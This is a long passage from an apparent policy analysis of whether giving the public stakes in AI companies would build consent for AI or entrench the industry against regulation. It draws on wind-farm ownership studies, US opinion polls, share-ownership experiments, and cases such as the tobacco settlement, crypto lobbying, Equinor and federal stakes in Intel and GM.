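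Studies of hypothetical wind farms avoid the problem of selection because the researchers decide which version each person sees. They find smaller effects than the village comparisons do. Knauf and le Maitre describe a Swiss experiment with 1,202 people in which offering shares or bonds barely changed support for a project. A South Korean experiment found no significant effect from either. In an Irish survey of 1,044 people, financial involvement raised acceptance, but people preferred forms that required less of them. These studies may understate the effect of ownership, because imagining a share in a wind farm is a poor substitute for living beside one for years. They still suggest that other differences between the villages explain a good deal of the large gaps in attitudes.

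### Money, control and fair process

A community that owns its turbines gets the profits and a say in where to put the turbines and how to spend the money. Hogan (2024), in *Why does community ownership foster greater acceptance of renewable projects?*, tried to separate these benefits using the 2021 Scottish survey. Residents rated how fairly the developer had involved them, how fairly the money was shared, and how much the turbines harmed the view, wildlife, house prices and tourism.

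In Point and Sandwick, acceptance depended on fair involvement and had no detectable link to fair sharing of the money, although the project brought in about £900,000 a year. In Caithness, acceptance depended on perceived harm and fair sharing, and involvement mattered only indirectly. In Dunvegan, where the co-operative had a share, involvement, sharing and harm all mattered. People seem to have judged a company mainly by the money it paid and the harm it did, and a community project by whether they had been involved.

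Hogan's method may overstate the importance of involvement. One of the two questions used to measure acceptance was whether residents approved of how the wind farm was planned, which is very close to asking whether the process was fair. People who dislike the turbines may also decide afterwards that the planning was unfair. Only 71 people in the analysis came from Dunvegan, so the finding about the co-operative is tentative.

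More control doesn't always make people happier, because it usually comes with financial risk. German residents in one of the reviewed studies worried about losing money on wind shares, and few wanted to buy any. Gigha's owners now face this risk because a subsidy for their turbines ends in March 2027, which will cut the income by nearly half, according to *Dancing Ladies Repowering Options* (2026), a memo to members of the community. Citizens with a free stake in AI companies could lose their dividends but not their savings, so they could vote on the fund's decisions without the risk that worried the German residents.

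Offering money on its own can backfire. Some of the Danes interviewed by Leer Jørgensen and colleagues saw the share offers and compensation payments as bribery, and thought the developers had made little effort to involve them. Hogan suggests that payments are more likely to look like bribes when people feel shut out of the decision. OpenAI discussed its proposed 5% gift with the Trump administration before the public had any say, so the gift could easily meet the same reaction. Asking people first whether they wanted a stake, and on what terms, might do more for the industry's legitimacy than making the gift a little larger.

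Wind farms still differ from AI in how they affect people. A neighbour may lose her view, some sleep and part of her house's value, but rarely her job. AI would also harm some people far more than others, whereas everyone in a village lives with the same turbines. And villagers can sometimes refuse a wind farm, but employees usually cannot stop their employer from adopting AI.

The islanders' support on Gigha also has limits. A person involved in the island's turbines told West Coast Today that a proposal for four more would probably be rejected, although most people the reporter spoke to liked the ones they had. The islanders accepted three turbines that have barely changed since 2005. AI companies release more capable systems every few months, and people who accepted one system might not accept the next.

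## What people think of AI, AI regulation and public ownership of AI firms

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and want the government to regulate it more. About two-thirds support giving the public a share of AI companies or of the wealth they create. The surveys below can't show whether owning a stake would change people's views of AI, because none of them compares the views of people who own shares with those of similar people who don't.

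### Worry about jobs, safety and speed

In June 2026, 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% felt more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). The concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that level since.

Americans have recently become more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) found that 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

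Pollsters get different answers on whether AI does more harm than good, probably because they offer different choices. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52% chose that answer, while 39% said it did more harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about people's day-to-day lives and offered no middle answer, and 53% expected more harm than good.

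People worry more about the country's jobs than about their own. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 58% expected AI to be bad for employment over the next ten years. In the spring round of the same survey, 29% worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, 41% did not, and most of the rest weren't working. Much of the concern is therefore about the country as a whole, and a dividend that protected people's own finances might not relieve it.

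Jobs are only part of the concern. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 44% of people chose safety and security as one of their two biggest worries, a category that covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. The economy and harm to society, such as fake content, each got 35%. A payment can make up for some lost income but doesn't prevent harms such as cyberattacks.

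Support for regulation is broad. Annenberg found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and Navigator Research found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

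People who use AI a lot are only slightly less likely to support regulation than people who don't. Annenberg found that 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Even among people who told Navigator Research that they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation. If owning shares gave everyone the opinions of people who love AI, a majority would still want more regulation.

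AI is still a lower priority for the public than the cost of living. Navigator Research asked people which five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who chose AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

### Votes against data centres

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. These votes are stronger evidence of public opposition than poll answers because they could stop construction, but they probably took place where opponents had already organised.

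Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of what people think of AI itself. Opponents complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026. Over the same period, the proportion who expected AI to harm the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Among heavy AI users, 60% opposed a local data centre.

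A national AI fund would spread its payments across the country, so people living beside a data centre would get no more than anyone else. If ownership could soften this opposition, it would more likely do so through a local share that paid for something residents could see, as the turbines did in the German village of Zschadraß.

### How many people want a public stake

On June 18 and 19, 2026, starting the day Sanders introduced his bill, the polling company Verasight asked people whether they supported or opposed the plan. Half of the respondents read that "a Senator" had proposed legislation requiring AI companies to "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American ...". The other half read the same description with Sanders's name.

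In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 69% supported the plan when the question left the senator unnamed and 64% when it named Sanders. That gap is close to what chance could produce. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans were in favour when Sanders wasn't named. Naming him cut Republican support to 48%. Support was much the same across income and education groups.

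Much of this support is soft. Only 21% strongly supported the unnamed senator's plan, while 48% somewhat supported it. The bill was at most a day old, so few people had probably heard much about it, and Verasight gave them no "not sure" option. About a third of respondents chose "not sure" on two other AI questions in the same survey that offered it.

Other pollsters have asked about sharing AI wealth in different words.

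| Poll | What people responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 18–19 | Moving half of AI companies' stock to a public fund | 69% in favour, or 64% with Sanders named |
| Just Capital | Whether everyone should benefit directly from the wealth AI companies generate | 65% agreed |
| Verasight, June 3–8 | Seven possible AI policies, of which they could tick any number | 40% ticked taxing AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend |

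Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that most groups preferred cash from a tax on AI profits to an ownership stake. The exception was the youngest adults, who leaned towards public ownership, share transfers and retraining. The newsletter doesn't give the exact questions or sample size, so this difference between age groups needs confirming.

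The dividend was narrowly the most popular choice in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), ahead of free retraining (37%) and easier access to unemployment benefits (36%). A public payment seems to stand out much less when people see it beside other ways of helping workers.

None of these questions mentioned the possible downsides of public ownership. Sanders's plan would halve existing shareholders' stakes in the AI companies, including those held through ordinary retirement savings. Support might fall if pollsters mentioned this. The closest thing to a stated trade-off is in a poll described in Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find*, in which nearly 60% preferred federal help for workers who lose their jobs to AI over incentives for American tech companies to innovate. But neither option involved ownership, and the pollsters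 told respondents that the incentives might let companies profit while eliminating jobs, which probably discouraged some people from choosing them.

Support for public ownership may also depend on whether the owner is called "the government" or "the American public." Opinion Today (2026) carried a CNBC report in July that voters were wary of government ownership in companies. Eleven months earlier, after the Intel deal, a survey of 600 people found support in both parties for the administration's action (The Washington Times, 2025). Neither poll was specifically about AI, and opinion may have changed as the government bought into more companies.

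### Why wanting a stake reveals little about its effect

People can support taking half of an industry's stock without liking the industry. In Verasight's survey, 37% said AI companies did more harm than good and 27% said they did more good. Adults under 30 supported the unnamed senator's plan most, with 81% in favour compared with 62% of people aged 65 and over. Yet Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that most under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI. Some supporters may see taking half the stock as a way to tax or restrain the companies.

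Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found that 63% of respondents agreed that AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations, and 78% felt they had little or no say in how companies and the government develop and regulate it. A public stake would give people a share of the gains, which could make the industry seem fairer, but a stake without votes would not give them more say. The survey also doesn't show whether people would accept job losses if they thought the industry was fairer.

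A poll about a proposed fund cannot measure the effect of ownership, because it does not show what owners think or what the same people would have thought without a stake. People are also bad at predicting their own reactions. No organised group in Alaska supported equal dividends when the legislature adopted them, but Alaskans later defended them for decades.

In Verasight's survey, only 17% said that big technology companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta had made their finances better, while 31% said worse. About 62% of adults own stock, so even if everyone who said "better" was a shareholder, at least seven in ten shareholders did not credit these companies with any improvement. Yet an ordinary index fund puts a good deal of its money in them. Some shareholders may have been thinking of prices or jobs, but many probably don't connect the companies with their savings. If so, owning the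 shares gives them little reason to defend the industry.

### Experiments on self-interest and AI

If people's views of AI follow their financial interests, learning that AI threatens their own type of work should make them want more regulation. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, tested this by telling people how technology would affect either routine, repetitive jobs or white-collar, cognitive ones, then comparing their answers with those of a placebo group.

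On average, the information changed views only modestly. People who knew more about technology responded strongly to the information about AI, in the direction Heinrich and Witko had predicted. People may therefore need some knowledge before self-interest affects their views, and the same probably applies to owning a stake. An owner has to understand that a rule could affect her shares before she can oppose it for that reason.

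Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States in late 2024 for a preregistered experiment. In the comparison group, 24% knew that language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction, less than the 33% expected from random guessing among the three answers. Yet 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to act on AI and automation.

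Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned most of their respondents to read a three-paragraph political statement. An optimistic statement about productivity and new jobs reduced the proportion who wanted intervention by 2.6 percentage points. A pessimistic one about worse working conditions and fewer jobs raised it by 6.7 points, and a balanced one raised it by 4 points. For comparison, owning shares for six weeks moved English investors' views on pensions by about 7.5 points. The English effects largely lasted a year, while Battiston and colleagues measured theirs immediately after people read the statement. But if a short statement can shift opinion this much, politicians' arguments about an AI fund could affect attitudes as much as the fund itself.

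Survey answers may be poor predictors of behavior. In the same experiment, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only around 3% signed one on Change.org. Among those who signed, 52% chose a petition that called for both promoting the technology and protecting workers.

Battiston and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected the workers' support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not their support for ordinary redistribution.

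Using AI can have a different effect. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) describes a mid-2023 experiment in which Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave some of 1,041 working-age British adults access to ChatGPT for three writing tasks. Those given access became more positive about AI and less likely to want the government to restrict it, while feeling no more at risk of losing their jobs. They also became more supportive of job guarantees and retraining. Similarly, owners in the English share experiment became less keen on regulating finance but did not turn against spending on the unemployed.

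In 2023, ChatGPT could help office workers with their tasks but could rarely replace them. Today's AI agents can finish a day's work unaided, so trying them might be much less reassuring.

In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) of Cornell University planned an experiment that comes closer to the question of ownership. They set out to recruit 1,500 people in June 2026. Participants would watch a video about technology replacing workers, one about technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economics lesson. Near the end, a random half would read that AI may raise the returns to owning businesses, shares and data centres, and that richer households own most of these assets.

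This message can't be used to test whether thinking about ownership changes views on AI regulation, because the questions on regulation come before it. Bottan and Preuss placed it just before questions about wealth inequality and taxes on capital, so it can be used to test whether people want to tax capital more after hearing who owns that capital. The message also doesn't give anyone a stake, so readers with no shares learn mainly that other people will profit, which could easily make them more hostile to AI.

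### A first comparison, and a direct test

A pollster could get a rough answer cheaply by adding one question about share ownership to an existing survey. Annenberg already asks how often people use AI, and it interviewed 93% of its spring respondents again in the summer. With data on income and education as well, an analyst could compare owners with similar non-owners and follow anyone who bought or sold shares between interviews.

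Selection would still bias the comparison, and adjusting for AI use could hide part of the effect if owning the shares led people to try the products. Only random assignment avoids both problems. A good experiment would also have to separate the effect of owning shares in AI companies from the effects of receiving a gift, following the stock market and watching a price, and could do so with five groups.

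| What each person receives | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| $2,000 in cash | Shows the effect of the gift alone |
| $2,000 in AI shares, which she can follow and trade | Shows the effect of a visible stake in AI |
| $2,000 in a broad index fund, which she can follow and trade | Shows whether owning any shares has the same effect |
| A $2,000 part of a pooled AI fund that pays about $80 a year and can't be sold | Imitates a public wealth fund with a citizen dividend |
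| $100 in AI shares, which she can follow and trade | Shows whether the size of the stake matters |

The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. If a proportion p of one group wants more regulation and a proportion q of another does, the usual formula is:

**people per group ≈ 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²**

The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while limiting false alarms to 5%. To detect a fall from 66% to 61%, each group needs about 1,450 people. Asking everyone the same questions before the experiment reduces that number. People's answers in the two rounds of Annenberg's panel correlated at roughly 0.6, which would reduce it by 36%, to about 930. Five groups of 1,000 would leave some room for dropouts, and the gifts would cost $8.1 million.

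Even $2,000 in AI shares is a weak test of financial self-interest, since a rule that cut AI share prices by 10% would cost the owner only $200. An experiment with fewer people could give each one $20,600, the value of one person's part of Sanders's fund. Giving about 240 people that amount in AI shares and another 240 the same amount in cash would be enough to detect a ten-point difference, and would cost just under $10 million.

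The experiment should last at least two years, because attention to a new gift may fade and AI share prices may crash. If it began in 2027, it would also cover the 2028 presidential election. As in the Israeli experiment, the researchers could make some randomly chosen shareholders sell early, which would help separate self-interest from learning.

The surveys should have no visible link to the investments. They should ask separately about AI companies, AI regulation and help for displaced workers, because the British experiments suggest that these attitudes can change independently. The questions should also include trade-offs, such as whether people would support a safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by 10%, or whether an employer should be free to replace staff with AI.

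Measuring behaviour would help, but petitions are a poor way to do it. If ownership reduced signing from 3% to 2%, the researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to detect the difference. They could instead give each participant $10 to divide between an organisation that campaigns for stricter AI rules and one that campaigns against them, so that everyone would give an answer.

People who lose their jobs during the experiment would be the most informative participants and the hardest to study. If 5% of a 1,000-person group lost their jobs each year, only about 100 would have done so after two years. Comparing two groups of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more, so the researchers would have to recruit heavily from occupations where AI is already replacing people.

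## Whether broad ownership would win consent for AI or block its regulation

A stake in AI companies could lead people to accept AI because they share in the industry's gains, as supporters of public ownership emphasize, or because restraining it would cost them money, as critics worry. Politicians and governments that profit from an industry have often rescued it or shielded it from competitors. But some have also taxed it heavily and tightened its rules, so a financial interest doesn't determine how they treat it.

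### The argument that ownership wins consent

People have more reason to accept a change that hurts them if they share in what it earns. OpenAI wants every citizen to have a stake, including people with no investments, according to passages of its plan quoted in Noema. The company says it will have failed if AI benefits only a few people while most lack agency. Sanders argues that the public has already earned a share. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, summarises his reasoning that AI companies built their systems on what the nation's and the world's creators had made.

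Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that the money matters less than whether the public gets a meaningful say in how a handful of companies remake work and public debate. They note that many European and Asian governments own parts of large companies, such as Volkswagen and Renault, and argue that this has limited the offshoring of jobs.

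Volkswagen is a good example of what such a say can achieve. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes, enough to block major decisions. In 2024 the company considered closing German factories for the first time. That December, workers' representatives accepted a deal that kept the factories open for the time being and cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 without compulsory layoffs. Employees also have half the seats on the supervisory board, so the state's stake alone doesn't explain the outcome.

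Supporters can also argue that AI companies already have owners who lobby for light regulation. In Roemer's model, those owners have less to gain from lobbying when shares are spread more widely. Under the pocketbook rule, owning a stake also gives voters a reason to weigh what a regulation costs.

Altman and Sanders disagree about how much control should come with the shares. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*, report that Altman told Sanders in June that he wanted the public to own part of AI companies but couldn't support 50%. Sanders wanted 50% because it would give the public decision-making power. Altman's proposal could pay people without giving them much say, so it satisfies only part of the argument for consent.

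### The argument that ownership blocks regulation

Critics fear entrenchment, in which so many people or institutions profit from an industry that rules against it become hard to pass. Zuckerman warns that a public fund may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition. Voters who counted on an AI dividend, as Alaskans count on theirs, might not want to risk it.

*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes the fullest case against such ownership. The government already regulates AI companies and buys their products. If it also owned them, a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered their value, and a procurement office might favour them over newer rivals. A president could put political pressure on them and justify it as protecting the public's investment. Baker, an economist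 on the left, shares that last worry and asks why any progressive would want to give Trump more power over companies.

The timing of OpenAI's offer gives the critics some support. The news came a week after the administration asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake would give the government an interest in such decisions. Investors told Axios that the idea looked like a publicity stunt.

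Part of this dispute is over terms. If a stake persuades someone to stop opposing an AI product, the company might call that consent and a critic might call it entrenchment. One way to tell them apart is to see whether people can still withdraw their support and change the industry's rules when evidence of serious harm appears. If the industry is entrenched, they can't, or they don't try because they would lose too much.

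### Members of Congress who owned the shares

*The Private Interests of Public Officials* (Peterson and Grose, 2020) tests whether politicians protect what they own. It uses records of more than 100,000 individual assets, taken from the investment disclosures that members of Congress must file, and examines five votes in the House of Representatives. The table compares a member who owned no shares in the affected companies with one whose holdings were one standard deviation above average.

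| Vote | Shares counted | Extra likelihood of voting yes | Probability of a link this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting banks and insurers merge, 1999 | Citicorp or Travelers | 1.1 points | 17% |
| Loosening the rules on derivatives, 2000 | Five large banks | No clear link | 25% |
| Bank bailout, first vote, 2008 | Failed or restructured financial firms | 5 points | 10% |
| Bank bailout, second vote, 2008 | Failed or restructured financial firms | 5 points | 15% |
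| Car industry bailout, 2008 | General Motors or Ford | 8 points | 0.1% |

The last column shows the results of a two-sided test, calculated from the estimates and standard errors that Peterson and Grose report. They treated results as significant at the 10% level. The 1999 vote and the second bailout vote meet that standard only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Only the car vote is significant at the usual 5% level.

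Peterson and Grose adjusted for party, ideology, total wealth, conditions in the member's district and campaign donations. But members chose their own investments, so the auto bailout vote doesn't prove that owning shares changed anyone's mind. A member who already had faith in the American car industry might have bought Ford shares and supported the bailout for that reason.

Three of the four links concern rescues. The 1999 vote was the only vote for looser rules with a detectable link, and the difference was about one point on a bill that passed 362 to 57. Similarly, ordinary shareholders in the surveys favoured the bank bailout more clearly than they opposed bank rules. Kimball (2026) warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that public ownership would give the government an incentive to make sure AI companies never fail. The House votes support that warning better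 than they support the fear of weak regulation.

House members' holdings in the affected companies predicted their votes more consistently than their overall exposure to the stock market did. Voting out of self-interest also makes more sense for a House member, who has one of 435 votes, than for a citizen, whose ballot almost never decides the outcome.

### States that lived on cigarette payments

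In November 1998, 46 American states settled their lawsuits against the largest tobacco companies. The companies agreed to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years and to continue paying after that. The annual payments fall when Americans buy fewer cigarettes, so the states gained a financial interest in cigarette sales without owning shares in the companies.

The states soon had a reason to protect the tobacco companies. In March 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, about $2.6 billion. Attorneys general from more than 30 states, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, asked for a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it.

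The states also passed laws that required tobacco companies outside the settlement to set aside money for each cigarette they sold. Without these laws, small rivals could have undercut the big companies and reduced the states' payments. This resembles Zuckerman's prediction that a public fund would protect AI companies from competition.

Very little of the money went to preventing smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids calculated that in the 2024 budget year states would collect $25.9 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes and spend 2.8% of it on prevention. This is weak evidence of entrenchment, because most states had spent even less on prevention before 1998 and legislators want money for other things.

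On the whole, tobacco control got stricter. The average state cigarette tax rose from under 50 cents a pack to nearly $2, and most states banned smoking in restaurants and bars. The share of adults who smoked fell from 24% in 1998 to about 11% in 2023.

The settlement's design helps explain why the states could do this. Each state gets a fixed percentage of a national payment, so it bears little of the loss when its own residents stop smoking. Suppose the companies pay 70 cents a pack and a new tax in a state with a 2% share prevents the sale of 100 million packs. The national payment falls by $70 million, but the state loses only $1.4 million of that, and it collects the tax on every pack that people still buy.

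With a national AI fund, voters across the country would bear the fund's whole loss from a strict federal AI law, while a state's voters would bear only part of the loss from a state law. If California passed such a law, Californians would bear only about 12% of the fund's loss, in line with their share of the population. Public ownership might therefore weaken federal regulation of AI more than state regulation, which would give AI companies another reason to want Congress to override state laws.

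### Crypto owners as a voting bloc

The cryptocurrency industry has tried to turn owners into a political force. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, said that 52 million Americans owned crypto and launched a campaign called Stand With Crypto to organise them. But the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2023 found that 7% of adults, or about 18 million people, had held or used crypto in the past year.

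Some evidence suggests that crypto owners voted differently. In a Fairleigh Dickinson University poll in August 2024, voters with crypto preferred Trump to Kamala Harris by 50% to 38%, while voters without it preferred Harris by 53% to 41%. Trump had promised to support the crypto industry. But crypto owners are disproportionately young men, a group that was already moving towards Trump, and this comparison can't separate the effect of ownership from that of age and sex.

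The crypto industry's best-known victory was in Ohio, where its main campaign group, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto. Brown lost by less than four points in a state Trump carried by eleven, so he ran well ahead of his party's candidate for president. Fairshake's advertisements hardly mentioned crypto, which suggests its strategists didn't expect the subject to win votes.

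Congress nevertheless passed the industry's favoured law on stablecoins, a kind of digital dollar, in July 2025 with votes from both parties. Fairshake's money and politicians' belief that crypto owners would vote on the issue probably mattered more than how those owners actually voted. A universal AI stake would let AI companies' lobbyists describe every American as an owner, even if the stake didn't change how anyone voted.

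### How Norway owns and regulates Equinor

The Norwegian state owns 67% of Equinor, the country's largest oil company, and taxes offshore oil profits at 78%. The state takes 78 øre in tax from each krone that Equinor earns at home, and its shares give it 67% of the remaining 22 øre, or about 15 øre. A rule that reduces the company's profit by one krone therefore costs the state about 93 øre.

The same calculation for AI companies starts from the 21% federal tax on American corporate profits.

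| Out of each dollar or krone of profit | Through tax | Through shares | Total public interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI company today | 21% | 0% | 21% |
| With OpenAI's 5% stake | 21% | 4% | 25% |
| With Sanders's 50% stake | 21% | 39.5% | 60.5% |
| Equinor in Norway | 78% | 15% | 93% |

Some critics quoted by Axios would rather tax AI companies than own them, but a tax on profits also gives the government a financial interest in those profits. OpenAI's offer would add only four cents per dollar of profit to the government's existing interest, while Sanders's plan would nearly triple that interest. Officials may pay more attention to a share price they see every day than to tax receipts, so the table probably understates the political effect of shares.

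Norway's experience suggests that a financial interest in an industry is not enough to prevent its regulation. The Norwegian state has a large financial interest in oil, yet it has charged offshore producers for their carbon dioxide emissions since 1991. That charge brings in revenue, which gave the state a selfish reason to adopt it, but safety rules don't. Norway still rebuilt its offshore safety rules after the Alexander L. Kielland platform capsized in 1980, killing 123 people, and those rules also apply to the state's own oil company.

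Norway splits responsibility for its oil industry between several bodies. The trade ministry looks after the state's shares, the energy ministry sets oil policy, one directorate manages the oil fields and a separate authority oversees safety. Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller compared ten oil-producing countries in *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (2011) and found that this separation worked well mainly where institutions were strong and parties competed for power. Countries without those advantages often did better when one body ran everything. Formal separation alone may therefore do little to protect an American AI regulator from a president who controls both the regulator and the fund.

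### Washington as shareholder and regulator

Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios, so the federal government's stake has gained a lot of value. No study has measured whether the government regulates Intel or the other companies it partly owns more gently than their competitors. But it has a potential conflict of interest, because the Commerce Department, which negotiated the Intel deal, also decides which advanced chips American companies may export.

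In July 2025, the Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. In the same deal, it guaranteed the company nearly twice the market price for its main product. The shares therefore didn't cause the guarantee, but the government could now lose money on them if it withdrew its support.

The Treasury owned about 61% of General Motors after the carmaker's 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that its own compensation fund later linked to 124 deaths. Federal safety officials had decided against a formal investigation in 2010, when the government was the main owner. But they had also decided against one in 2007, before the government owned any shares, so ownership is a poor explanation for the 2010 decision. In 2012, while the government still owned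 more than a quarter of GM, the administration adopted rules meant to nearly double the fuel economy of new cars by 2025.

The best systematic evidence comes from facilities that governments own outright. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. Public facilities broke environmental laws more often. When public power plants and hospitals violated the Clean Air Act, regulators were about 20% less likely to fine them than private violators. Most of these public facilities belong to local governments, which can fight a regulator politically and would pay any fine with taxpayers' money. A company in which the government has a 5% stake is very different from these facilities.

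The government's stake in OpenAI would also be small next to the federal budget. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values it at about $42.6 billion. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 2%, the government would lose about $850 million on paper, roughly what it spends in an hour. A loss that small shouldn't sway a decision about a dangerous model, but a president who had promised to make Americans rich from AI might find news of the loss harder to accept.

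### What each design would do

The cases suggest that some features of a public stake affect consent and entrenchment very differently.

| Design choice | Consent | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Whole market instead of AI companies alone | Weaker, since people may not connect the payment with AI | Much lower |
| Shares people can follow instead of cash | More likely to change their outlook | Higher |
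| Votes attached to the shares | Higher if people trust whoever casts them | Lower or higher, depending on who that is |
| Fund run apart from the regulator | Little direct effect | Lower where institutions are strong |
| Payment that doesn't rise with AI profits | People can count on it but gain nothing from AI's success | Lower |

A stake in a single AI company is the hardest option to defend. It would give the government a reason to favour that company over its competitors, and the students with Starbucks shares didn't come to like Starbucks more. Taking the same percentage of every large AI company would remove the reason to favour one of them, but the industry would still have millions of owners, and new companies would still have to compete against ones the government partly owned.

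A fund that owned the whole market would dilute its owners' financial stake in AI. Zuckerman notes that seven big technology companies with heavy investments in AI make up roughly a third of the S&P 500. If a rule took 10% off the value of those seven companies, someone with $20,600 in an S&P 500 index fund would lose about $690. She would lose $2,060 if the fund held only those seven. She might recover some of the loss if the rule made AI safer or cheaper for the other businesses in the index.

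Shares that people can follow and trade create the sharpest conflict between winning consent for AI and being able to regulate it. They have the best record of changing attitudes, but in England the change included less support for regulating finance. An AI company would probably choose this design whether it wanted public goodwill or wanted to avoid regulation. Cash payments do less to change people's outlook. Recipients may become loyal to the payment itself, as in Alaska, but that does little harm to regulation as long as the size of the payment doesn't depend on AI profits.

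If a fund invested worldwide, like Alaska's, and paid a fixed amount, a rule that cut AI share prices wouldn't reduce anyone's payment unless the fund ran short. But people would then have less to gain from AI's success, and Trump expects those gains to win them over. According to Axios, Anthropic supports capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. That would send more to those with the best reason to object, though officials would have to decide which jobs count as exposed.

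Votes could let the public restrain companies directly, as Sanders intends. LPE Project, which published an essay by the law scholars behind his tax, describes the public as owners with a voice inside the firms. But a government can also use votes to protect a company or its own friends. Lower Saxony's experience is mixed. The state sits on Volkswagen's board, but it was American regulators who exposed the company's cheating on diesel emissions in 2015. That October, the state's premier sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech about the scandal before he gave it.

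A government can have some control over a company without sharing in its profits. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the federal government received a "golden share" that pays nothing but lets the president veto certain decisions, including plant closures. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected. A golden share in each AI company could let the public block a dangerous release without giving up dividends, since the share wouldn't pay any. But it wouldn't spread any wealth, and as Baker's objection suggests, it would concentrate power in whoever held it.

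Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) favors AI systems run by public institutions, because competition from them could push companies to behave responsibly. The public would gain some influence over AI without depending on the companies' profits.

### People who bear the harm and own nothing

OpenAI's plan would give a stake to every citizen, but not to the more than 20 million noncitizens living in the United States. Sanders argues that AI rests on the work of the world's creators, but his fund would pay only Americans. Call centres and similar businesses in the Philippines employ nearly two million people, many of whom serve American customers. If AI replaced these workers, they would get no dividend and have no vote on American regulation.

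A public stake could turn Americans against rules that protect people abroad. Suppose a regulation would cost AI companies $10 billion and prevent $4 billion of harm to Americans and $20 billion of harm to foreigners. If Americans owned no shares in the companies, they would gain $4 billion and lose nothing. If the American public owned half the companies' shares, it would gain $4 billion but lose $5 billion, so voters who considered only their own finances would reject the rule even though its total benefits were more than twice its cost.

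Norway's oil policy follows this pattern. The state has been strict about safety and pollution in its own waters, but it continues to license new fields. Norway exports nearly all of its oil and gas, so most of the emissions from burning them occur in other countries. Other exporters do the same without a state oil company, and Norway might have done so without a stake in Equinor.

Foreigners could also lose as investors. Norway's public wealth fund owns more than 1% of Nvidia and has large holdings in other American technology companies. If Congress took half the stock of companies like these, Norwegians would fund part of the dividend paid to Americans.

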